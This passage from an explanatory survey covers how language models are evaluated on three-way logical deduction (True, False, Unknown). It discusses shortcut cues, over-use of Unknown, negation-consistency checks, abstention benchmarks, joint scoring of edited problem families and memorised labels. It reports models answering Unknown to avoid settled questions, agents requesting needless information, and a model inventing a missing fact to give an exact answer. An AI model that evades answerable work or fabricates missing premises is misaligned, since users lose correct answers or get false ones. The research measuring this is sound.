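| ProverQA | Three | 82.4% | 67.6% |
| ProofWriter | Three | 95.5% | 90.7% |
| ProntoQA | True and False only | 100% | 98.6% |

Removing one of the two proof attempts hardly changed accuracy on the test without Unknown, where a solver that fails to prove a conclusion can safely answer False. Accuracy fell on the other three tests, where the same failure leaves both False and Unknown possible. Some of that drop may instead come from no longer having the two attempts to compare.

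Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Without the attempt to prove the negation, the model lost 13.1 points on FOLIO, 7.1 on ProverQA and 5.9 on ProofWriter, but none on ProntoQA.

### Statistical cues in the data

An older experiment with BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, shows most clearly that high accuracy can come from cues. It comes from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SimpleLogic, a set of problems with facts such as "Alice is smart" and rules such as "if smart and cautious, sad". The label is True if the facts and rules prove a given statement and False if they don't, so there is no Unknown label.

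They generated problems in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and then works out the labels. The "labels first" method decides which statements will be True and then picks facts and rules to match. Either method can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, but they produce some kinds of problem more often than others. BERT's accuracy depended heavily on whether the training and test problems came from the same method:

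| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

The rules of logic are the same in both sets, so a model that had learned them would have done well on both. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed that BERT was large enough to do this by setting its internal numbers by hand so that it solved every SimpleLogic problem. Training on a mixture of both sets didn't help much. The resulting model scored 55.2% at depth 6 on a slightly altered version of the labels-first problems, where a coin toss would get 50%.

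BERT had learned to use the number of rules as a cue. In the rules-first set, about half of the problems with 38 rules were True, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. This pattern comes from the logic itself rather than the generator, because adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable. When the researchers selected training problems so that the number of rules no longer predicted the label in most cases, BERT's accuracy on labels-first problems at depth 6 rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

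Removing every such cue is impractical. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% had the label True. The share rose to 97.5% among those whose average rule length also fell in a particular range, and to 99.1% among those that also had a particular number of rules. To balance the labels for that one combination, the researchers would have had to generate at least 55 times as many problems.

Three-way tests can have the same weakness. Adding consistent premises can change an item's correct label from Unknown to True or False, but never back to Unknown, so problems with more premises will tend to have fewer Unknown labels unless the designer prevents it. QMFOLBench uses every combination of depth, width and number of distractors equally often for each label, which removes the simplest cues of this kind.

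Cues in the conclusion are easier to detect, because a researcher can hide the premises and check whether a model still scores higher than it would by always choosing the most common label. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues did this with the photograph captions that Bowman and colleagues had collected. A simple classifier that saw only the second caption got about 67% of the labels right, twice the rate of guessing. The paid workers' wording gave clues to the label. For example, they used "no" and "nobody" more often when they wrote contradictions.

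A model could probably also score well on QMFOLBench with the premises hidden, because the form of the conclusion varies with the label. GPT-5.4 without reasoning evidently didn't use this shortcut, though. Most False items have a conclusion of the form "there is an animal that …", and a model that had learned the pattern would have labeled them False, not Unknown. A high score on this check shows only that a shortcut is available, and the check can't detect cues in the premises, such as the number of rules.

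### One error, several causes

Some wrong labels can come from mistakes in carrying out a correct method rather than from shortcuts. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested models on easy but tedious tasks, including working out whether long logical formulas are true. Some models guessed or looked for quick ways to eliminate answers. Others followed a correct method but got one of the steps wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake, a model will complete a 5-step proof correctly 95% of the time, but a 20-step proof only 82% of the time.

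Such slips can cause almost any wrong label. A model that overlooks a rule will often answer Unknown, and one that drops a "not" may reverse True and False. Either early stopping or occasional slips could therefore explain a rise in false Unknowns as proofs get longer.

Repeating a question helps to distinguish a slip, which usually won't recur, from a shortcut, which tends to produce the same error again. GPT-5.4 at high effort got the item about nest-building animals wrong, answering that the premises neither establish nor rule out such an animal. It got the same item right after Zheng and colleagues added five distractors. Distractors don't make a proof easier, so the first answer looks more like a slip than a shortcut, though one pair of answers is weak evidence.

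Some errors rule out particular causes. Qwen3-32B called 20.6% of the False items True, and neither stopping early nor treating unproved statements as false would produce that answer. It must have made some other mistake, such as a faulty step or a misreading of the conclusion. Errors confined to one topic, like DeepSeek's in mathematics, are good evidence that the model used outside knowledge or that the items are flawed, because slips and unfinished searches should affect all topics about equally. A False answer on an Unknown item is much less informative, because the model may have treated an unproved statement as false, disbelieved the conclusion, reversed a rule or misread the question.

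Researchers can also test a suspected habit by warning the model against it. Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, collected a model's wrong answers on 100 FOLIO problems, had another model sort them by type, and added advice about the most common types to the prompt. On the 203 validation items, this raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 75.1% to 81.3% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 75.6% to 82.5%. The models could evidently solve some of the items they had been getting wrong. But the study judged errors against the published labels, some of which are wrong, so part of the gain may come from learning the annotators' assumptions.

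## When a model uses Unknown to avoid answering

A model may answer Unknown because it has established that the premises leave the conclusion open, or because it couldn't work out the answer. Answering Unknown after a failed search can still be sensible. Suppose the three labels are equally common and a solver finds 60% of the proofs that exist. Of the items where it finds no proof, about 56% are open, 22% are True and 22% are False. Unknown is then the best guess, but the solver has not deduced that the conclusion is open.

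### Offering Unknown on questions that have an answer

In *WAKENLLM*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied why models answer Unknown when the premises settle the question. In a 2026 revision, they named one cause "abstention inflation", which means that models answer Unknown more often simply because the prompt offers it. They gave 500 items from FLD and 500 from FOLIO, half True and half False, to three lightweight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. One prompt allowed only True or False, and another added Unknown. Both asked for step-by-step reasoning.

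With the extra option, the models answered Unknown on 34.5% of the items, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. They answered Unknown more often on FLD (38.6% to 69.4% of items) than on FOLIO (15.4% to 22.2%). Some of the Unknown answers on FOLIO may have been correct, since the audit by Brunello and colleagues changed 7 of 45 settled labels to Unknown.

Adding an Unknown option to four-option multiple-choice questions about science, medicine, general knowledge and logic lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. No model chose Unknown on more than 7.4% of the questions in any collection.

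Ling and colleagues then varied the third option, Unknown, in the logic prompts. Moving it to first or second place changed the rate of Unknown answers by at most 4.1 points. Replacing the word with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference. When the replacement was a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it where they would have chosen Unknown, so the rate changed by at most 6.2 points.

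They conclude that the extra option triggers the effect whatever the option means. But they still asked models whether the hypothesis was "true, false, or undetermined", so a model could easily work out what "Cerulean" was for. The experiment shows that models can infer the purpose of an oddly named option. To show that meaning is irrelevant, they would also have had to remove "undetermined" from the instructions.

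The models still chose Unknown more often when it was correct. They chose it on 85.1% of open items from the same two collections. Given that rate and their rate on settled items, about 71% of their Unknown answers would be correct in a test with equal numbers of open and settled items.

### How many answers did the models know?

Ling and colleagues went back to the settled items that a model had called Unknown, removed that option and told the model to choose True or False. It got 66.1% of them right. Since a model that knew nothing would get half of them right by guessing, that figure needs a correction. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses on the rest, then:

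share correct = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2 × share correct − 1

With 66.1% correct, *k* is about 32%. By this estimate, the model could have answered correctly without guessing in roughly a third of the false Unknowns. The share ranged from 5% to 67% across models and collections. GPT-5.4-nano had the lowest share, on FLD, where its 52.5% accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

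Ling and colleagues call 32% a strict lower bound, but two features of the rerun could make it too high. The follow-up prompt told the model that the question could be reasoned out and instructed it to "pay more attention and avoid mistakes". The model also had its earlier reasoning in its context. Some of the correct answers may have come from a better second attempt, and the model may not have worked them out when it first answered Unknown.

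A two-way question is also easier, because a model that can't prove the conclusion can answer False by elimination. Suppose True and False items are equally common, and a model proves 32% of the True items on its second attempt and answers False to everything else. It gets 32% of the True items and all of the False items right, which is 66% overall. According to the formula, the model would know 32% of the answers, but it would have derived only 16%.

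Comparing the models' accuracy before and after the Unknown option was added gives an estimate of how often they answered Unknown on items they could solve. If a model answers Unknown only where it would otherwise have guessed, half of those guesses would have been right, so accuracy should fall by half a point for each point of Unknown answers. An Unknown rate of 34.5% should then lower accuracy by about 17 points. Accuracy actually fell by 19.8 points, which implies that the models would have been right on about 57% of the items they answered Unknown. After correcting for lucky guesses, this means they could solve only about 15% of those items. This calculation assumes that any switches between True and False on the other items cancel out.

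Correcting for guessing also changes how to read what Ling and colleagues call their clearest case against genuine uncertainty. GPT-5.4-nano got 61.9% of the FLD items right without the Unknown option, yet answered Unknown on 69.4% when it could. After the correction, 61.9% implies that it solved about 24% of the items and guessed on the other 76%, so genuine uncertainty could explain Unknown answers on those items. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 78.4% right, which implies that it solved about 57% and guessed on 43%, and it answered Unknown on 42.4%. Both models answered Unknown about as often as they would have if they had used it in place of guessing, although the overall rates can't show whether they did so on the right items.

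Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had answered Unknown because the question was too difficult or because the information was insufficient. The models chose insufficient information at least 94.6% of the time. If an item is correctly labeled True or False, that explanation is wrong, but a model would give the same explanation if it had searched for a proof, found none and concluded that none existed. The explanation therefore isn't evidence that the model had found the answer.

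In three repeats, the models gave the same answer each time on 66.1% of the items they had wrongly called Unknown. Independent draws at each model's average rate would have produced only 8.2%, so the Unknown answers were not random slips. A lasting preference for Unknown could explain this, but so could items that are consistently too hard for the model.

### Looking for a hidden answer

Ling and colleagues propose that a model often has the evidence for True or False but overrides it at the last moment and answers Unknown. They looked for signs of this in the model's reasoning traces and internal layers.

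The traces were checked with DeBERTa, a small language model trained to judge whether one passage supports or contradicts another. DeBERTa failed to find the correct label in 34.4% of the traces for settled items without the Unknown option, and in 37.0% with it. This 2.6-point increase is far smaller than the 19.8-point fall in accuracy, which seems to suggest that the reasoning stayed intact and only the final answer changed.

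The traces that ended in a false Unknown don't support that conclusion. DeBERTa classified 40.6% of them as supporting the correct label, 37.4% as supporting the opposite label and 22.1% as undecided. Of those it classified as supporting either label, only 52.0% supported the correct one, which is no better than chance. DeBERTa also makes mistakes. It processed long traces in pieces and used the piece with the strongest verdict, so it could find support for True or False in a trace that contained arguments for both and reached neither conclusion.

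Two traces in Ling and colleagues' paper look more like unfinished searches than overridden answers. When GPT-5.4-nano had to choose True or False on an FLD item, it proved that "Kendra is presidential" by combining five premises. With Unknown available, it identified the last rule it needed and looked for a premise that stated the rule's condition outright. It found none and stopped, without finding the steps that would have established the condition.

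In the other, from FOLIO, the premises imply that Jack is human and that he is either human or a phone, but not both. "Jack is a thing and an iPhone" is therefore False. GPT-5.4-nano answered Uncertain, FOLIO's word for Unknown, and its trace concludes only that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone. Ling and colleagues treat that trace as having reached False. But a conclusion that the premises don't force may be either False or Unknown, and the trace never rules out that Jack is a phone.

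To examine the layers, they used three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A language model processes its input through a sequence of layers, and researchers can estimate which word each layer favors. Adding Unknown to the prompt raised its score relative to the other two labels, mostly in the last 8 of the 33 layers. On a logarithmic scale, the final increase was:

| Version of Olmo-3-7B | Increase for Unknown |
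|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, on examples of prompts and good responses | 11.7 |
| Base model, before such tuning | 5.4 |
| Trained from the base model by reinforcement learning | 0.6 |

The comparison suggests that instruction tuning makes models more likely to answer Unknown when the prompt offers it. But any model that follows instructions should become more likely to write a word once the prompt allows it. The experiment also asked for a one-word answer with no written reasoning. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the middle layers contained the correct label. The final layer looked much the same for false Unknowns as for items the model got wrong when Unknown wasn't offered.

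Tests on Google's open Gemma models also suggest that instruction tuning can cause false Unknowns. In the two smallest of four model sizes, tuning improved accuracy on FLD but added between 0.8 and 1.5 points of false Unknowns for every point of accuracy gained. In the two largest, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, tuning still improved accuracy and added few false Unknowns. Ling and colleagues suspect that the training examples cause the problem. Examples where the question has no answer and examples where the model merely failed to find one both end in "I don't know", and training rewards both in the same way.

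The results may not apply to the public versions of the three commercial models. Ling and colleagues tested copies run by a partner company, and they report that these copies performed very differently from the public versions. False Unknowns became more common as proofs got longer, so stronger models should produce fewer of them on the same items.

### Asking about the opposite statement

A false Unknown is easier to detect if the model also judges the negation of the conclusion, because if a conclusion is Unknown, its negation must be Unknown too. This relation is called negation consistency. If a model answers Unknown to "Ben is an engineer" but True to "Ben is not an engineer", at least one answer must be wrong.

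Checking whether a model's answers to H and ¬H are consistent can reveal an error, but it can't confirm that an answer is correct. A model passes if it always answers Unknown, or if it answers Unknown to H and repeats that answer for ¬H only because it ignores the word "not". Ignoring negation is a real risk. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their answer only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time when a prompt was negated.

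Huang and colleagues used negation consistency to correct answers as well as check them. They tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 204 FOLIO items, using the logical formulas instead of the English so that a program could negate each conclusion exactly. They required the models to return a label with no written reasoning and instructed them not to use Unknown to express uncertainty about their own reasoning.

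Both models gave many false Unknowns, possibly to avoid answering. GPT-5.2 answered Unknown on 41.5% of the items whose correct answer was True or False, and Claude did so on 72.6%. Claude's overall accuracy was 42.2%, not far above the 33.8% it would have scored by answering Unknown every time. The prompt forbade written reasoning, and either model might do much better if allowed to write it out.

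The correction method, consistency-guided decoding, works as follows:

1. Ask for the label of H and, separately, the label of ¬H.
2. If one is True and the other False, accept the answer for H.
3. Ask again about any statement labeled Unknown. If the model still answers Unknown, it must name the missing premise.
4. If only one statement now has a True or False label, use that label to answer for H, swapping True and False if it came from ¬H.
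5. If both are still Unknown, ask two yes-or-no questions: do the premises entail H, and do they entail ¬H? A single yes settles the answer. Two yeses or two noes leave it Unknown.
6. If the model has given H and ¬H the same settled label, ask it to choose between the two consistent answers.

Suppose a model answers Unknown to "Ben is an engineer" and True to its negation. If it gives the same answers when asked again, step 4 correctly changes the first answer to False. But this step can also spread a mistake. If the model correctly answers Unknown to "Ben may enter" but wrongly answers True to "Ben may not enter", the step replaces the correct Unknown with an incorrect False.

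The 204 items comprised 135 settled and 69 open ones:

| | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, full method | Claude Sonnet 4.5, one question | Claude Sonnet 4.5, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.7% | 68.1% | 42.2% | 49.0% |
| False Unknowns (of 135) | 56 | 49 | 98 | 72 |
| Unsupported verdicts (of 69) | 8 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

GPT-5.2 became more accurate without an overall increase in True or False answers to items whose correct answer was Unknown. Claude wrongly answered Unknown 26 fewer times, but it wrongly answered True or False 8 more times when the correct answer was Unknown. This improved Claude's accuracy, but a user who would rather get no answer than a wrong one might not find the change worthwhile.

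The method used 4.4 questions per item for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 for Claude. Huang and colleagues didn't compare it with asking the original question that many times and taking the most common answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. But extra questions alone are not enough, since an earlier version with three questions and a simpler rule for combining the answers gave GPT-5.2 no gain on 500 training items. The researchers also found that discouraging Unknown on every item was unreliable and sometimes produced errors on open items.

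### Models that abstain too little

Most research on abstention (declining to give a definite answer) reports the opposite problem, that models answer when they should abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains 20 collections with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. Others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. A model gets credit for saying that it doesn't know, pointing out the problem or asking for clarification.

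To measure the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average on questions where they should have abstained. Their abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy on answerable questions had improved. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy but left its abstention on unanswerable questions the same or worse. The reasoning traces often contained expressions of doubt, even though the final answer was definite.

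The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old, and the responses were judged by another language model, which was 88% accurate on a sample checked by people. Newer studies found similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions from six model families. Abstention lagged further behind ordinary accuracy in the reasoning versions, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than people given a sample of the same kinds of questions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on instructions for robots, found that higher reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 models less likely to abstain.

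Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often a model notices missing information separately from how often it abstains. After they trained a Qwen3 reasoning model on problems with missing premises, it noted the missing information in its traces for 77.8% of such problems but abstained on only 63.6%. This is the reverse of the pattern Ling and colleagues propose, and the evidence for it is more direct, because the traces show that the model sometimes noted the missing information and answered anyway.

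One problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. It gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the initial rate. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes how a model can notice the omission, invent a rate and calculate an exact price.

### How a model can abstain both too much and too little

The experiments seem to conflict partly because they count different things. In the main experiment by Ling and colleagues, every item has an answer, so every Unknown is an error. The main AbstentionBench score counts only questions that call for abstention, so a model that never gave a definite answer would get full marks. A model can both abstain when it should answer and answer when it should abstain, but each measure can detect only one of these errors.

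Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite apparently uses Unknown to avoid answering. It wrongly answered Unknown on 38.6% of Ling and colleagues' settled FLD items, though there are doubts about the copy of FLD they used. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) gave the same model multiple-choice mathematics questions with the correct option removed. They told it to answer ABSTAIN if no option was valid, and that it would lose a point for a wrong choice. It still chose a wrong option on 16.2% of the questions. The rate was 13.6% on questions it had consistently answered correctly when the right option was there, so ignorance doesn't explain most of these errors. GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 11.6% of all the altered questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 20.7%.

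The two tendencies probably differ because a failed attempt leaves the model with a candidate answer in some tasks but not in others. When a search for a proof fails, the model has no candidate, so Unknown is the obvious answer. When a payphone problem lacks a rate, the model can assume one and still produce a number. In a multiple-choice question, one option will usually look better than the rest even if none is right. This would also explain why adding Unknown to ordinary multiple-choice questions had so little effect on the models that Ling and colleagues tested.

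Li and Gu's results fit this explanation. They tested Qwen3-8B on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, mostly in mathematics, science and history. When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, the model abstained on 47.8% of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones. When a two-sentence instruction told it to abstain if the information was insufficient, it abstained on 78.7% of the unanswerable questions and still none of the answerable ones. Permitting abstention therefore doesn't necessarily cause false Unknowns. The models in the logic experiment recognized open items at a similar rate, 85.1%, but also called 34.5% of the settled items Unknown.

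Ling and colleagues recommend longer reasoning to reduce false Unknowns, but it can also give the model more chances to invent a missing fact and answer True or False when the correct answer is Unknown. Better deduction doesn't have to make a model worse at recognizing open questions, though, since GPT-5.4's reasoning mode reduced both kinds of error on QMFOLBench.

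## Testing several versions of the same problem

The correct answer for "Ben may enter the lab" is Unknown, and a model that answers Unknown whenever it is unsure will get it right without considering that Ben might have a guest pass. A researcher can learn more by changing the premises and asking again. A model that deduces its answers will change them when the edit changes the correct answer, and only then. A model that relies on a shortcut, such as responding to a particular word, will often give the same answer when the correct one has changed, or a different answer when it hasn't.

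Two small edits to the badge premises produce the other two labels. Adding "Ben has a guest pass" makes "Ben may enter the lab" True. Adding "Only people with a badge or a guest pass may enter the lab" and "Ben has no guest pass" makes it False. Five methods would answer as follows:

| Method | Original premises | Ben has a guest pass | Only badge or pass holders may enter, and Ben has no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
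| Valid deduction | Unknown | True | False |
| Always answer Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Answer False if a premise about Ben contains "no" or "not", and True otherwise | False | False | False |
| Treat the unproved as false | False | True | False |
| Apply the rules forwards only | Unknown | True | Unknown |

Every method gets at least one version right, and two of the shortcuts get two right, but only valid deduction gets all three. Applying the rules forwards fails on the last version, which requires reasoning backwards from the fact that Ben has neither a badge nor a pass.

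*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed testing models on groups of questions like these, in which slight edits change the correct answer. Adversarial examples are nearly the opposite, because their edits change a model's answer but not the correct answer.

### Scoring a family as a whole

A family is the set of all versions of one problem. Joint scoring counts a family as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. Suppose each family has one True, one False and one Unknown version:

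| Way of answering | Accuracy | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| The same label every time | 33.3% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | (1/3)³ = 3.7% |
| 90% accuracy on each version, with independent errors | 90% | 0.9³ = 72.9% |

The model in the last row has a joint score 17 points below its accuracy even though it uses no shortcut. With ten versions per family, its joint score would be 35%. A gap between accuracy and joint score therefore does not prove that a model uses shortcuts.

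A model's errors on different versions of a problem are not independent, because the versions share most of their premises. A model that misreads a shared rule may get the whole family wrong. This concentrates its errors in a few families, so the joint score is higher than it would be if the errors were independent. A model that uses a shortcut that ignores the edit gets at least one version wrong in every family, which spreads its errors out and lowers the joint score.

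*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) examines which joint scores are possible at a given accuracy. If a model has accuracy *a* on families of *k* versions, its joint score is at most *a* and at least the larger of 0 and 1 − *k*(1 − *a*). With 90% accuracy and three versions, the joint score can range from 70% to 90%. With two-thirds accuracy, it can be as low as zero, which is what the forwards-only solver would score on families like Ben's.

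### Changing only the rule for missing facts

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) keeps the facts fixed and changes only how the model should treat missing facts. It presents each of 320 scenarios, about settings such as hospital access and software deployment, under three rules: open-world, closed-world and locally closed. The locally closed rule lists certain properties as complete and treats missing facts as false only for those properties.

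In one scenario, a program called Service F has passed its unit tests. A service may deploy to production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval, but the premises don't mention approval. A program labels "Service F may deploy to production" in three steps:

1. It applies the rules to the stated facts until nothing new follows. If the statement is among the results, the label is True.
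2. If not, it checks whether the premises explicitly deny the statement. If they do, the label is False.
3. Otherwise, the statement is missing. The label is Unknown under the open-world rule and False under the closed-world rule. Under the locally closed rule, it is False if the statement's property is on the list of complete properties, and Unknown if it isn't.

For Service F, the list includes permission to deploy, so the locally closed label is False. The prompt gives the full rule, so the model doesn't have to infer which convention applies.

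In 192 core scenarios, the label depends on the rule. The other 128 scenarios are controls, in which the premises prove or explicitly deny the statement and the label never changes. Belardinelli and colleagues ran six models three times each, with these average results:

| Model | All 960 items | Core scenarios fully right | Locally closed, False is correct | Locally closed, Unknown is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
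| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |

A method that always treated missing facts the same way would score 70% overall without getting a single core scenario fully right, and Llama 4 Scout scored only 71.2%. The overall scores are high because the controls are easy. The averages imply that every model got at least 97% of the control scenarios right under all three rules. The models could therefore use stated facts well but had difficulty with missing ones.

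DeepSeek V4 Pro made about 61 errors per run, clustered in about 43 of the 192 core scenarios. If the errors had been independent and equally frequent, it would have gotten about 71% of the core scenarios fully right, rather than 77.4%. Mistral Medium 3.5 made about 42 errors in 41 scenarios, nearly all on locally closed items where the answer should have been False.

Under the locally closed rule, three models always recognized when a missing fact should stay Unknown, but they often answered Unknown when the fact should have counted as false. A general preference for Unknown would produce this pattern. Mistral Small did badly on both kinds of item. Random guessing between False and Unknown would have got about half of each kind right, so Mistral Small probably made a systematic mistake, such as checking the list for the wrong property.

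Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the items are clear and the labels correct. The study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it doesn't show how common these errors are among the strongest models.

The core score was also more sensitive than overall accuracy to randomness in the models' output. When Belardinelli and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall accuracy fell from 93.6% to 90.6%, while the share of core scenarios it got fully right fell from 77.4% to 61.1%.

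### When the label becomes a decision

Belardinelli and colleagues also asked the models to act on the same items by approving a request if the statement was True, denying it if the statement was False, and asking for more information if it was Unknown. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the right action 93.5% of the time. When a missing fact counted as false and the correct action was to deny the request, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for more information in 21.8% of cases, Mistral Medium 3.5 in 23.4%, and Llama 4 Scout in 45.6%. Llama 4 Maverick never did.

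These unnecessary questions account for nearly all the wrong actions by DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5. In the deployment scenario, such an agent would ask for more information even though the record is complete. This would cause delay but wouldn't let an unapproved service through.

Other errors could do more harm. One version of the problem had two sources, one complete for certain properties and the other incomplete. In 29.7% of the relevant cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a statement as false because it was missing from the incomplete source. An agent that did this might refuse an approved request because the approval was recorded somewhere else. Mistral Medium 3.5 gave the right truth value 91.6% of the time, but only 79.3% of its answers also named the right source and treated the missing fact correctly.

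Another version changed which properties were complete during a conversation, from none to all and then to only some. In half of the 100 conversations, the final list still included the property in question, so the answer should have stayed False. Llama 4 Scout went back to Unknown in 97.3% of these cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4.0%. A model can therefore respond to a rule change without checking whether it affects the question.

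### One question, three sets of premises

ClosureBench mainly tests whether models follow a stated convention, and no core scenario has a True version. *Clause-Factored Bilateral State Grounding and Scoped Passivity for Counterfactual Open-World Deductive Reasoning* (Jia, Yao and Yang, 2026) tests deduction more directly, with 200 triplets based on ProofWriter. Each triplet keeps the conclusion fixed and edits the premises so that the conclusion is True in one version, False in another and Unknown in the third. These edits are counterfactual, meaning they change what the premises assume.

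For example, suppose that Anne is quiet and rough, that quiet, rough things are cold, and that cold people are kind. "Anne is kind" is then True. If the first rule becomes "quiet, rough things are not kind", the conclusion is False. If the original rules stay but the premise that Anne is quiet is removed, the conclusion is Unknown. Other edits swap names, reverse a rule or remove one of two conditions that a rule needs. A program checked every label by applying the rules.

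Jia and colleagues trained three small versions of T5, a language model Google introduced in 2019, on about 10,000 ProofWriter questions and then tested them. They compared these with their own system, which turns each sentence into support for or against particular facts and passes that support along the rules. They also tried Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on 40 of the triplets, but they didn't test any leading model.

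| System | Ordinary questions | Triplets fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues' system | 87.0% | 79.2% |
| Recurrent-depth T5 | 78.9% | 55.3% |
| T5-small | 74.2% | 47.7% |
| Flan-T5-small | 65.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with three worked examples | 70.0% | 50.0% |

The lower triplet scores don't by themselves show that the models used shortcuts, because independent errors would have lowered the scores even more. At 74.2% accuracy, T5-small would get 41% of triplets fully right if its errors were independent. This comparison is rough because the ordinary questions are not the ones in the triplets. Scores also varied with the choice of triplets. On another 200 triplets that Jia and colleagues used during development, T5-small got only 25.2% fully right.

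Qwen3-1.7B's score partly reflects a limit on how much it could write. With a limit of 384 tokens (short pieces of text), almost none of its reasoning traces finished, and it got 5% of the triplets right. The 50% in the table comes from a limit of 2,048 tokens, which about a quarter of the traces still hit before finishing.

A different experiment gives much clearer evidence that joint scoring can expose a system that doesn't reason. Jia and colleagues switched off the part of their system that applies rules. On the development data, it still answered 57.8% of ordinary questions correctly, but it got only 0.2% of the triplets fully right. With that part switched on, it scored 87.9% on ordinary questions and 90.7% on triplets. Without the triplet score, the 57.8% could be mistaken for modest reasoning ability.

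However, their system's success depended heavily on simple sentences. When paid workers paraphrased the problems, the system answered all four questions correctly in only 1.3% of families, because the workers often put several facts into one sentence and the system was designed to handle one at a time. A low joint score can therefore come from a failure to read the English, even when the method for applying rules is sound.

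### Models that keep the old answer

A model that saw a test's questions and answers during training may repeat a remembered label even after an edit has changed the correct one. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) tested for this in *Beyond Surface Forms* using FOLIO, which has been public since 2022. They made single edits to its formulas, such as replacing "or" with "and" or deleting a "not", and used a theorem prover to find the new label. A language model then changed the English to match.

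The experiment covered seven models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. The largest, Gemma 3 27B, gained 3.6 points of accuracy on edits that left the label unchanged and lost 23.3 points on edits that changed it. On the edits that changed the label, five of the other models lost between 16 and 29 points, and Phi-4-mini lost 4.7.

Either remembered answers or harder questions could explain this difference. Replacing an exclusive "either … or" with a plain "or" can break a proof and make the correct answer Unknown, and many models have difficulty with Unknown items. Gemma 3 27B gave the original label on 27.5% of the items whose label had changed. Some of these answers may be wrong guesses rather than memory, because the original label is one of only two wrong answers. A model that got 40% of these items wrong, and chose between the wrong labels at random, would give the original label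 on 20% of the items.

In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) put both versions of each problem in one conversation, so the model saw its first answer before judging the edited premises. He calls it inertia when a model keeps a correct first answer that the edit has made wrong, and over-flip when it abandons a correct first answer after an irrelevant edit. Qwen3-1.7B showed inertia in 60% of the cases where it could have. It changed its answer correctly when a new premise supported the conclusion, but never when an edit removed the support or contradicted the conclusion. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B answered Unknown after every edit, which happened to be correct whenever the edit had removed the support. The tests used only 20 or 30 conversations per model, so the distinction between the two errors is more useful than the percentages.

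### Edits that should change nothing

A model should also keep its answer when an edit doesn't affect the logic. Such an edit might reorder the premises, change Ben to Carl, or replace "has a badge" with a nonsense word. Distractors and the topic swaps in QMFOLBench are also edits of this kind. Negating the conclusion is slightly different, because a True answer should then become False, and a False answer True.

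Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, applied 20 kinds of logically neutral edit to problems from FOLIO, ProverQA and a third collection, LogicNLI. They asked six models about 3,091 pairs, each with an original and an edited version. The examples here adapt their edits to the badge problem:

| What the edit changes | Example | Pairs with inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| The set of premises | Put the premises in another order, or repeat one | 16.3% |
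| The form of a statement | "Every engineer has a badge" becomes "Everyone either is not an engineer or has a badge" | 24.8% |
| Names and properties | "Ben has no badge" becomes "*a* does not have property *P*" | 33.1% |
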